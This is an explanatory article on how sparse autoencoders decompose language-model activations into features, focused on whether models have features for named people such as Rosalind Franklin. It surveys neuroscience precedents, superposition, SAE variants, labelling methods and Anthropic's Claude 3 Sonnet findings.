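# Sparse autoencoders and the search for features that stand for named people and authors in large language models

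## What does it mean for a language model to have a feature for a person?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To make each prediction, it computes many numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. Some appear to stand for individual people. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model made by Anthropic, contains "features" for famous people, including Rosalind Franklin. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the model's numbers as a short list of active features.

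### From a sentence to activations

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "Rosalind Franklin studied DNA with X-rays" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer name like "Rosalind" may become two or three tokens. The model then assigns each token a list of numbers, called its embedding. At this point, the list for "Franklin" is the same as it would be in a sentence about Benjamin Franklin.

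The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this works in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes a result and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream is a few hundred numbers long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. The list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token is called an activation.

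The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. MLP layers process each token separately and consist of neurons, simple units that each output a number that is larger the better the input matches some pattern. In the example sentence, only an attention layer can carry "Rosalind" over to "Franklin". Because the model processes tokens from left to right, an activation can reflect the chemist, rather than any other Rosalind or any other Franklin, only from the last token of the name onward.

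### Units that respond to one person

The idea that one unit might stand for one person comes from neuroscience. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, Konorski and Lettvin developed similar versions of it at almost the same time in the 1960s. Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to a familiar person, such as one's grandmother, which became known as a "grandmother cell".

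The best-known evidence came decades later, when Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The team showed each patient around 90 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, noted which ones set off a response, and later showed different pictures of the same subjects. Of 993 units (single neurons, or small clusters that the electrode could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same subject, which was a person in 38 cases. One unit fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. Another, in a different patient, fired for photographs of Halle Berry,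 a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name.

The authors explicitly declined to conclude that the brain keeps one cell per celebrity. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects. A half-hour session also covers only a tiny part of what a patient could recognize, so a cell that seems to respond only to Aniston may well have other triggers that nobody tried. The Aniston unit also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

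Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, an image of the word "spider" and spiders themselves. Every CLIP model the team examined also had a Donald Trump neuron. To see how selective it was, they hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Of the images that activated it most strongly, beyond 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Images of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon produced weaker responses.

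Goh and colleagues describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". They add that CLIP has no dedicated neuron for the vast majority of people it recognizes and represents them with combinations of neurons. For example, the Trump neuron's weak response to Pence is part of how the model represents Pence. In its own account of the work, OpenAI reports that CLIP could often tell that a photo came from San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the activations encoded this information as a direction or in some more complicated form.

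### Polysemantic neurons

Interpretable neurons are harder to find in language models than in vision models. When Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last vision layer, they judged 76% interpretable. By contrast, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, as opposed to a monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one concept. A researcher learns very little from seeing a polysemantic neuron fire on "Franklin".

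Training can favour a neuron that responds to more than one thing, because this can lower the model's loss. Bricken and colleagues give a small example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the right token there, but in the other three situations it has to split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss drops to ln 2, or about 0.7.

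Several papers from 2026 suggest that researchers dismissed neurons too quickly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control how a model handles subject–verb agreement. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for small groups of neurons that recur across millions of prompts. These groups could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts.

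*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons with the features learned by transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as a learned feature's, but its weaker ones were less consistent. Neurons also did much worse on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers selected the neuron and the learned feature that best detected it, then inspected the text that activated each most strongly. The learned feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. A full name is this kind of phrase, so a neuron for Franklin may be hard to find.

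Yet single neurons can represent well-known names surprisingly well. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) took 200 popular people, places and other entities and ran short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" through seven models. For each entity, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying the Barack Obama neuron's activation by −3 cut a normalized score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this sort of test, and the effects were weaker in the other models. At least one language model therefore has something like grandmother cells for some famous names, but these results give no reason to expect one for every person.

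### Directions and superposition

Most work on features looks for directions instead of single neurons. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. A neuron corresponds to one axis of the space, while a direction generally mixes many axes in fixed proportions. Directions also suit the residual stream because its axes are not special. If the whole stream were rotated and the layers adjusted to match, the model would behave exactly as before.

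The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions. Bricken and colleagues write it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is a number for how strongly that direction is present. A feature is such a direction together with its strength on a given token. On the token "Franklin" in the example sentence, the sizeable terms might belong to directions for Rosalind Franklin, for scientists and for the subject of a sentence, with nearly all the others at zero. To estimate how much of a concept an activation contains, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) explains, one projects the activation onto the concept's direction. Researchers can also add to the activation along the direction and see how the output changes.

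The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. There is plenty of support for the claim that *some* concepts are directions, but evidence for one concept doesn't show that another is also a direction. The survey cites work that found directions for the relation between a country and its capital but none for the relation between a company and its chief executive, a pairing that occurs less often in text. Researchers therefore have to check whether a given model has a direction for Rosalind Franklin.

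In *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can all be at right angles to one another, and a model can discuss far more people, places and topics than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail, models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

A model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, three arrows of length one, drawn 120 degrees apart from the centre of a flat sheet of paper, can stand for Franklin, Feynman and Paris. If a token is about Franklin alone, the activation lies along the Franklin arrow. Projecting it onto that arrow gives 1, and projecting it onto either of the others gives −0.5, which the model can treat as zero. If Franklin and Feynman are both present, their arrows add up to a single arrow halfway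 between them, and the projection onto each is 0.5 instead of 1, an effect called interference. If all three are present, they cancel completely, and none of them can be detected from the activation.

The arrangement works only if the concepts seldom appear together. That is a fair assumption for language, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, as Elhage and colleagues observe. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. These were toy networks with made-up data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would generalize to real ones.

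Superposition would also explain many polysemantic neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the architecture fixes the axes while training determines the feature directions, and the two need not line up. One neuron can therefore respond partly to several features.

Real models have much more room than a sheet of paper, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out the limits when a simple projection has to recover every feature. With *m* total features and at most *k* active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for a fixed tolerance of error, and the paper proves that no scheme can do much better. Under this formula, doubling the total number of features requires very few extra dimensions,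 while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. A model therefore has the capacity for features for an enormous number of people, but the proof doesn't show whether training puts them there.

### Talked about, writing, or speaking

A researcher might find a direction that becomes active when Rosalind Franklin comes up and label it "Rosalind Franklin", but the label doesn't establish what the direction tracks.

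A person feature is active on mentions or descriptions of one individual. The Halle Berry unit, the Trump neuron in CLIP and the Obama neuron in Qwen are all examples, since each responds to a person as subject matter.

A feature could instead track whether Rosalind Franklin wrote the text. Her scientific papers are about DNA, coal and viruses, and contain little about her. Such a feature would have to respond to her wording, topics or way of arguing, even where her name doesn't appear. This kind of information in the activations is called an author signal.

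Or the feature could track who is speaking. When a user asks a chat model to answer as Franklin, the model produces the text, but Franklin is the character speaking, and "I" refers to her.

| Text | Is Franklin talked about? | Did Franklin write it? | Is the model speaking as Franklin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biographer's account of her work | Yes | No | No |
| A page of her lab notes that never names her | No | Yes | No |
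| A chat model's reply after a user asks it to play her | Yes, in the user's request | No | Yes |

In ordinary text the three meanings tend to apply together, so they are easy to confuse. A signed letter, for example, includes its author's name. A request for role-play has to name the role, so a plain person feature would probably be active there even if it had nothing to do with who is speaking. An experiment to tell the meanings apart needs texts like those in the table, where one meaning applies and another doesn't.

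Researchers studying other features have faced the same difficulty. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that finding a feature connected with lies does not show which of these applies to a model. Lee and colleagues make a related point about research on gender, a label that covers both a study testing whether a direction turns "king" into "queen" and a study of bias in sentences about nurses.

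Yona and colleagues tested whether switching on a single neuron could make a model answer questions about a particular entity without seeing its name. They replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average activation of many entities, and then switched on the neuron for one entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron. Switching on the Obama neuron turned the question into one about Obama, but the experiment did not test whether the model was now answering *as* Obama, or whether the same neuron would respond to Obama's own prose.

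## How does a sparse autoencoder break an activation into features?

If the linear representation hypothesis holds for concepts such as Rosalind Franklin, chemistry and grammar, an activation is a weighted sum of directions. The activation doesn't show which part relates to which concept, and a researcher starts out knowing neither the directions nor the weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both from a large sample of activations, without labelled examples of any concept.

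A dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers, so infinitely many combinations of features add up to the same activation. Bricken and colleagues explain that only sparsity makes it possible to choose among them, because few combinations are left if nearly all the weights have to be zero. Even then, finding the exact answer is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, so an SAE finds an approximate answer. Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it can handle billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at reading features as the model's own layers.

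### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the strength of feature number i is, in slightly simplified notation,

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, the same length as the activation x. The dot product eᵢ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the activation points in the same direction as the weights. The bias cᵢ is a learned number that raises or lowers the result. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A feature is active on a token if its strength is above zero.

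The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

The result x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a learned offset, and each d is a learned list of numbers that gives a feature's direction. This is the same equation as in the linear representation hypothesis, except that the d's can have any length.

### The loss

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over the sample:

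L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term, the squared reconstruction error, is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term penalizes active features, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The researchers choose the constant λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and worse reconstructions.

Penalizing the number of active features (L0) would be more natural than penalizing the sum of their strengths (L1). But training works by following the effects of tiny changes to the weights, and a tiny change nearly always doesn't change the number of active features.

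The penalty includes the length of each d because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making any feature sparser. If the penalty were just λ times the sum of the strengths, halving every strength and doubling every d would cut it in half and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Training could repeat this until the penalty had almost vanished. Multiplying each strength by the length of its d prevents this, because the product stays the same. Templeton and colleagues therefore treat this product as the feature's activation, and d scaled to length one as its direction. Bricken and colleagues had earlier solved the same problem by fixing the length of every d at one.

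### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses the three arrows from the previous section, all of length one: d₁ = (1, 0) for Franklin, d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) for Feynman and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866) for Paris. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, so each e equals its d, and all biases are zero. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also tied their encoder to their decoder this way in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but they let the encoder learn biases.

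| Input | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2d₁ = (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| d₁ + d₂ = (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.433) | 0.25 |

The first input contains only the Franklin direction, at strength 2. The other two directions give negative readings, which ReLU sets to zero, and the decoder reconstructs the input exactly.

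The second input contains Franklin and Feynman, each at strength 1. Interference lowers each reading to 0.5, as before. The SAE finds the right two features, but at half their strength, so its reconstruction is half the size of the input. The strength of a feature on a token can therefore depend on what else is present. The Franklin feature may be weaker in a passage that also discusses Feynman, even if the model represents Franklin just as strongly there.

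The correct strengths, (1, 1, 0), would give no error, but no encoder of this form can find the correct strengths for every input. For Franklin to have a strength of 1 whether she appears alone, with Feynman or with Paris, her encoder weights would need a dot product of zero with both d₂ and d₃. The three directions add up to zero, so the dot product with d₁ would also be zero, and the Franklin feature would have the same strength on every input. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) discuss attempts to get closer to the strengths one would find by solving the problem separately for each activation, but caution that getting closer would not show that the features are the right ones.

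A larger dictionary could reduce the penalty by adding a fourth feature that points halfway between Franklin and Feynman. This feature would rebuild d₁ + d₂ on its own at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, compared with 2λ for the two separate features at their correct strengths. If two people nearly always appear together, like Watson and Crick, training may favour a feature for the pair even if the language model represents them separately. Researchers have seen SAEs learn such combinations in toy models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

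Interference is usually weaker in real activations, which have many more dimensions. But Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar meanings have small angles between them, so the directions for related people may well overlap. If the direction for Crick has a projection of 0.5 on the direction for Franklin, a token about Franklin alone, at strength 1, also gives a reading of 0.5 for Crick. A bias of −0.5 on the Crick feature removes this false reading, but it also reduces the reading for a genuine mention of Crick from 1 to 0.5.

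### Shrinkage, and better rules for choosing features

The worked example ignored the penalty, which makes strengths come out too low even when nothing interferes, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature is present at strength 1 and the SAE gives it strength f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the case λ = 1, where the loss is smallest when the SAE rebuilds only half of the feature. The penalty lowers strong and weak features by the same amount, so a feature whose true strength is below λ/2 gets a strength of 0. The reduction is larger for features that partly cancel. At λ = 0.2, the best strength is 0.9 for Franklin alone, but 0.8 each for Franklin and Feynman together.

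Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the problem to the encoder's double job of deciding which features are active and estimating how strong they are. Only the first job needs a penalty, so in their Gated SAE one part of the encoder switches features on or off, another part sets their strengths, and the penalty applies only to the switching part. On language models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs had no noticeable shrinkage and needed about half as many active features as ordinary SAEs for a similar quality of reconstruction. Most of this improvement came from learning better directions, since correcting the strengths in an ordinary SAE achieved only a small part of it. Raters who judged 342 features without knowing which kind of SAE they came from found the Gated ones slightly easier to understand, but the difference could have been chance.

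JumpReLU SAEs do much the same thing with a simpler encoder. Each feature has its own learned threshold. Readings below it become zero, and readings above it stay unchanged. With a threshold of 0.6, the false reading of 0.5 for Crick becomes zero and a true reading of 1 stays at 1. McDougall and colleagues also replace the L1 penalty with one on the number of active features, so nothing in the loss pushes the strengths down. Because a count provides no useful gradient, they train the thresholds with an approximate one. However, a threshold doesn't solve the problem of interference. In the second row of the table, a threshold of 0.6 would remove both Franklin and Feynman.

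In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the L1 penalty. Their TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings on each token, sets all others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This avoids the shrinkage caused by the L1 term and lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. At the same sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs, and the gap grew with dictionary size.

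The drawback of a TopK SAE is that it uses the same number of features, k, for a comma as for the name of a famous scientist. The choice of k can also matter a great deal. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens. With k = 50 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, it keeps the 204,800 largest readings in the batch, so a complex token can have more than 50 active features and a comma can have fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a token's features no longer depend on the other tokens in its batch. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Compared with JumpReLU, its results were mixed on how well the language model still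 predicts text from the reconstructions.

None of these comparisons shows which SAE has the most meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could rebuild every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each, and we would learn nothing from it.

### Dead features

Some features stop activating during training and never start again. If a feature's reading is negative on every activation, ReLU always returns zero. Small changes to the feature's weights then don't affect the loss, so training doesn't adjust them.

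Dead features can waste most of a dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, and about 65% were dead in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues dealt with the problem by resampling, which meant periodically finding features that had not been active for many steps and resetting their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. In their main dictionary, 168 of 4,096 features still died.

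Gao and colleagues used two other remedies. They started training with the encoder's directions equal to the decoder's, and they added a second loss term that trains the dead features to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. In their 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, only 7% of the features were dead at the end of training. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses the same kind of loss term and reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs.

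The stated size of an older dictionary can thus be much larger than the number of concepts, including people, that it covers. Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the sample, which is typically 10 million tokens. A feature for an obscure chemist could count as dead just because she doesn't appear in that sample.

### Splitting, absorption and nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary can add new concepts, but it can also divide one concept among several features, which Bricken and colleagues named feature splitting. They trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same model and looked for features that respond to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They found one in the dictionary with 512 features, three in the one with 4,096, and many more in the one with 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the",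 each in a different kind of context. A feature for a single person, such as Franklin, could presumably split too, into one for her photographs of DNA and another for her life.

In a related problem called absorption, a specialized feature replaces a general one on some inputs. A "scientist" feature might be active on most scientists but not on Franklin, because the direction of the Franklin feature already includes what she shares with other scientists. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that one can't infer from an inactive feature that the information is missing from the activation.

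Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are meant to reduce both problems. Researchers put the features in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next. The first thousand features, say, have to rebuild the activation as well as they can on their own, then the first ten thousand, and then the whole dictionary. The early features have to cover general concepts because the smaller dictionaries don't include the specialized features that come later. The method changes only the loss, so researchers can combine it with JumpReLU or BatchTopK, which control which features are active. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs this way but still list whether it resolves splitting as an open question.

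### How features get their labels

Training gives each feature a number but no name. Because there are thousands or millions of features, researchers use a language model to name most of them, a procedure called automated interpretation.

The usual method for describing a feature and testing the description comes from work at OpenAI in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues collect pieces of text on which a feature is active and ask a language model to write a short description of what they have in common. The language model is then given only this description and some new text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

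Cunningham and colleagues list results for the first five features of one dictionary, without selecting for quality. GPT-4 described the first as "parts of individual names, especially last names", which scored 0.33. Another, described as the letter W and words that begin with it, scored 0.55. A third, described as actions that a subject or object performs, scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. Labels from this period therefore need to be read alongside their scores.

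Later methods mostly vary the test. McDougall and colleagues give a language model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and ask it to pick the ones that activate the feature. Rarely active features, which should include most person features, scored slightly better than common ones. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about a thousand activating passages per feature fit the proposed description. This measures specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They found sensitivity harder to measure, because it requires finding passages that contain the concept and checking that the feature is active on them.

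Because of that gap, a bad label can still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scores high on the 2023 test because the word appears whenever the feature is active, even though most uses of "stop" don't activate the feature. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. A feature that is active only when a text discusses Franklin's missed Nobel Prize could easily be labeled "Rosalind Franklin".

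A good score also doesn't prove that the language model learned the concept. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their model to destroy everything it had learned, then trained an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features were active on a single token, such as "nature", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. But Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a later study in which trained and randomized models got similar average scores in several settings. Single-token features may explain some of this similarity, and they are a particular worry with names. A feature that responds to the token "Einstein" wherever it occurs would score well as an Einstein feature without encoding anything about physics or the man.

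Lamsiyah and colleagues propose treating a feature's label as a hypothesis. The label has weak support if the only evidence is a selection of texts that activate the feature, and better support if it correctly predicts activity on new texts, including ones where the feature should be inactive. The strongest evidence comes from tests on near misses, which for a Franklin feature would include passages about Maurice Wilkins, her colleague at King's College London, and about other people called Franklin.

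### The first results, in 2023

Two groups published the founding results within weeks of each other. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, tiny even compared with GPT-2. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion of its MLP activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 features.

One feature in it responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. But Arabic text does not always activate the feature. In several random examples, it was inactive on the Arabic prefix for "the", where a different Arabic feature was active. No single neuron does the same job. The closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

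To find out whether this feature was typical, one author scored a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which was which. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that the feature or neuron was easy to interpret. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that he could not even guess what the neuron represented. In an automated test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

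Bricken and colleagues also replaced the model's MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer normally provides, and 94.5% with their largest dictionary. Gao and colleagues later argued that such percentages overstate an SAE's quality, because the baseline is a model whose activations are all set to zero. In the residual stream, this damages predictions so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Their GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% by this measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Some of a model's information about a person may be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

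Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers, and focused mostly on the residual stream. They compared SAE features with individual entries of the stream, random directions, and directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. In the early layers, SAE features had much higher label scores than any of these, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. The researchers could not tell whether SAEs work less well there or whether the features are harder to describe, since late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

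In one experiment, researchers used a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone, whom the model should predict is "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place, recorded the feature activations, and copied some of them into the run with Bob. They had to copy fewer SAE features than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. The features therefore carry information that the model uses to choose a name. But the names in these sentences don't refer to real people, so the experiment doesn't show what the model knows about any particular person.

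### The SAEs researchers use now

Training a full set of SAEs is expensive, so most researchers outside the large companies use sets that others have released. Google DeepMind released one such set, *Gemma Scope* (2024), for the open model family Gemma 2. Researchers still use it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) tests Gemma Scope SAEs alongside newly trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka ones.

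Google DeepMind (2025) released the successor, Gemma Scope 2, on 19 December 2025. It covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues describe JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Most have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, but the residual stream also has SAEs with about a million features at four depths in each model. The team also made a version of every SAE for the chat model by training the original further on real user prompts and Gemma's own replies. These versions matter for research on role-play because a chat model adopts a persona in its own turns.

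*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines feature labels for Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, because these are the tools people use. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and McDougall and colleagues are more interested in putting SAEs to practical use than in inventing new kinds.

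Newer sets of SAEs cover other models. Qwen-Scope, from May 2026, has TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each SAE has 32,000 to 128,000 features, with either 50 or 100 active at a time. Only one of the seven models, Qwen3.5-27B, is a chat model. Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) released SAEs made at the company Goodfire for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. In *Gemma 4 SAEs*, the independent contributor David Chanin offers a Matryoshka SAE with about 131,000 features for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

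Many of these sets are on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse more than 50 million features and other directions, along with the texts that activate them. A user can search the labels for Franklin's name, or run a sentence about her through some of the models and see which features become active. The second method is safer because a label search misses any Franklin feature with a poor label. A label search may also find nothing because the widest Gemma Scope 2 dictionary has about a million features, compared with 34 million in the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, and so has far less room for individual people.

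## What did Anthropic find about real people inside Claude 3 Sonnet?

The best-known person features come from Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues published their study of it that May. Earlier SAE research had used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on one this large. The team studied the chat model that customers were using, not the base model underlying it.

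### Three dictionaries from one layer

The team trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to contain the most abstract concepts. They also suspected that models often build up a single feature over several layers. The residual stream adds together the outputs of all earlier layers, so an SAE trained on it is more likely to capture all of such a feature. These SAEs still miss anything that later layers add, including the identity of the person a passage is about if Sonnet computes it only in those layers.

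| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger dictionary must be trained for fewer steps. The team ran many smaller SAEs to find the best balance. As compute increased, the best number of features rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these results to decide how long to train the 34M-feature dictionary.

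In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so as much as 35% may be missing from the features. An SAE that always returned the average activation would explain 0%.

Anthropic trained the SAEs on text similar to Sonnet's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations between a user and the assistant. The SAEs therefore had little chance of learning a feature that is active only when Sonnet plays a character in a chat.

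Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE features were just individual neurons. They compared a random selection of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers gave no separate figure for person features, so Sonnet could still have something like the Obama neuron that Yona and colleagues later found in Qwen.

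### Six famous people

The study reports "many" features for famous individuals but doesn't give a number. The researchers found them by looking through the dictionaries, and they present a sample of six, all from the 4M dictionary: Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. The Franklin feature is labeled 4M/1834043, which means it is number 1,834,043 in that dictionary.

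For each feature, the paper shows five short excerpts chosen from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. The texts come from two public collections, the Pile and Common Crawl, and many look like forum comments or film dialogue.

| Person | Subjects of the excerpts | How the excerpts refer to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman | A lecture on symmetry, why water expands, his gambling, his memoirs | Full name in four, "Feynmann" in one |
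| Thatcher | Her death, her working-class voters, her time in Downing Street | Name or title in four, only "her" in one |
| Lincoln | The Civil War, the end of slavery, his character | "Abraham Lincoln", "Abe", "lincoln" and all capitals |
| Earhart | Her last flight, the storm, the search for her bones | Full name in four, only "her" in one |
| Einstein | A biography, his thought experiments, a documentary about his brain | Surname only, in all five |
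| Franklin | Her X-ray images, Watson and Crick, the Nobel Prize | Full name in four, surname only in one |

The Lincoln excerpts are good evidence that the feature tracks more than a particular string of letters. A tokenizer will usually split "Lincoln", "lincoln" and "LINCOLN" into different tokens, and the feature is active on texts with all three. The Einstein excerpts are much weaker evidence because, although they cover several sides of Einstein's life and work, every one contains his surname. A feature that responded only to the token "Einstein" could have produced the same list.

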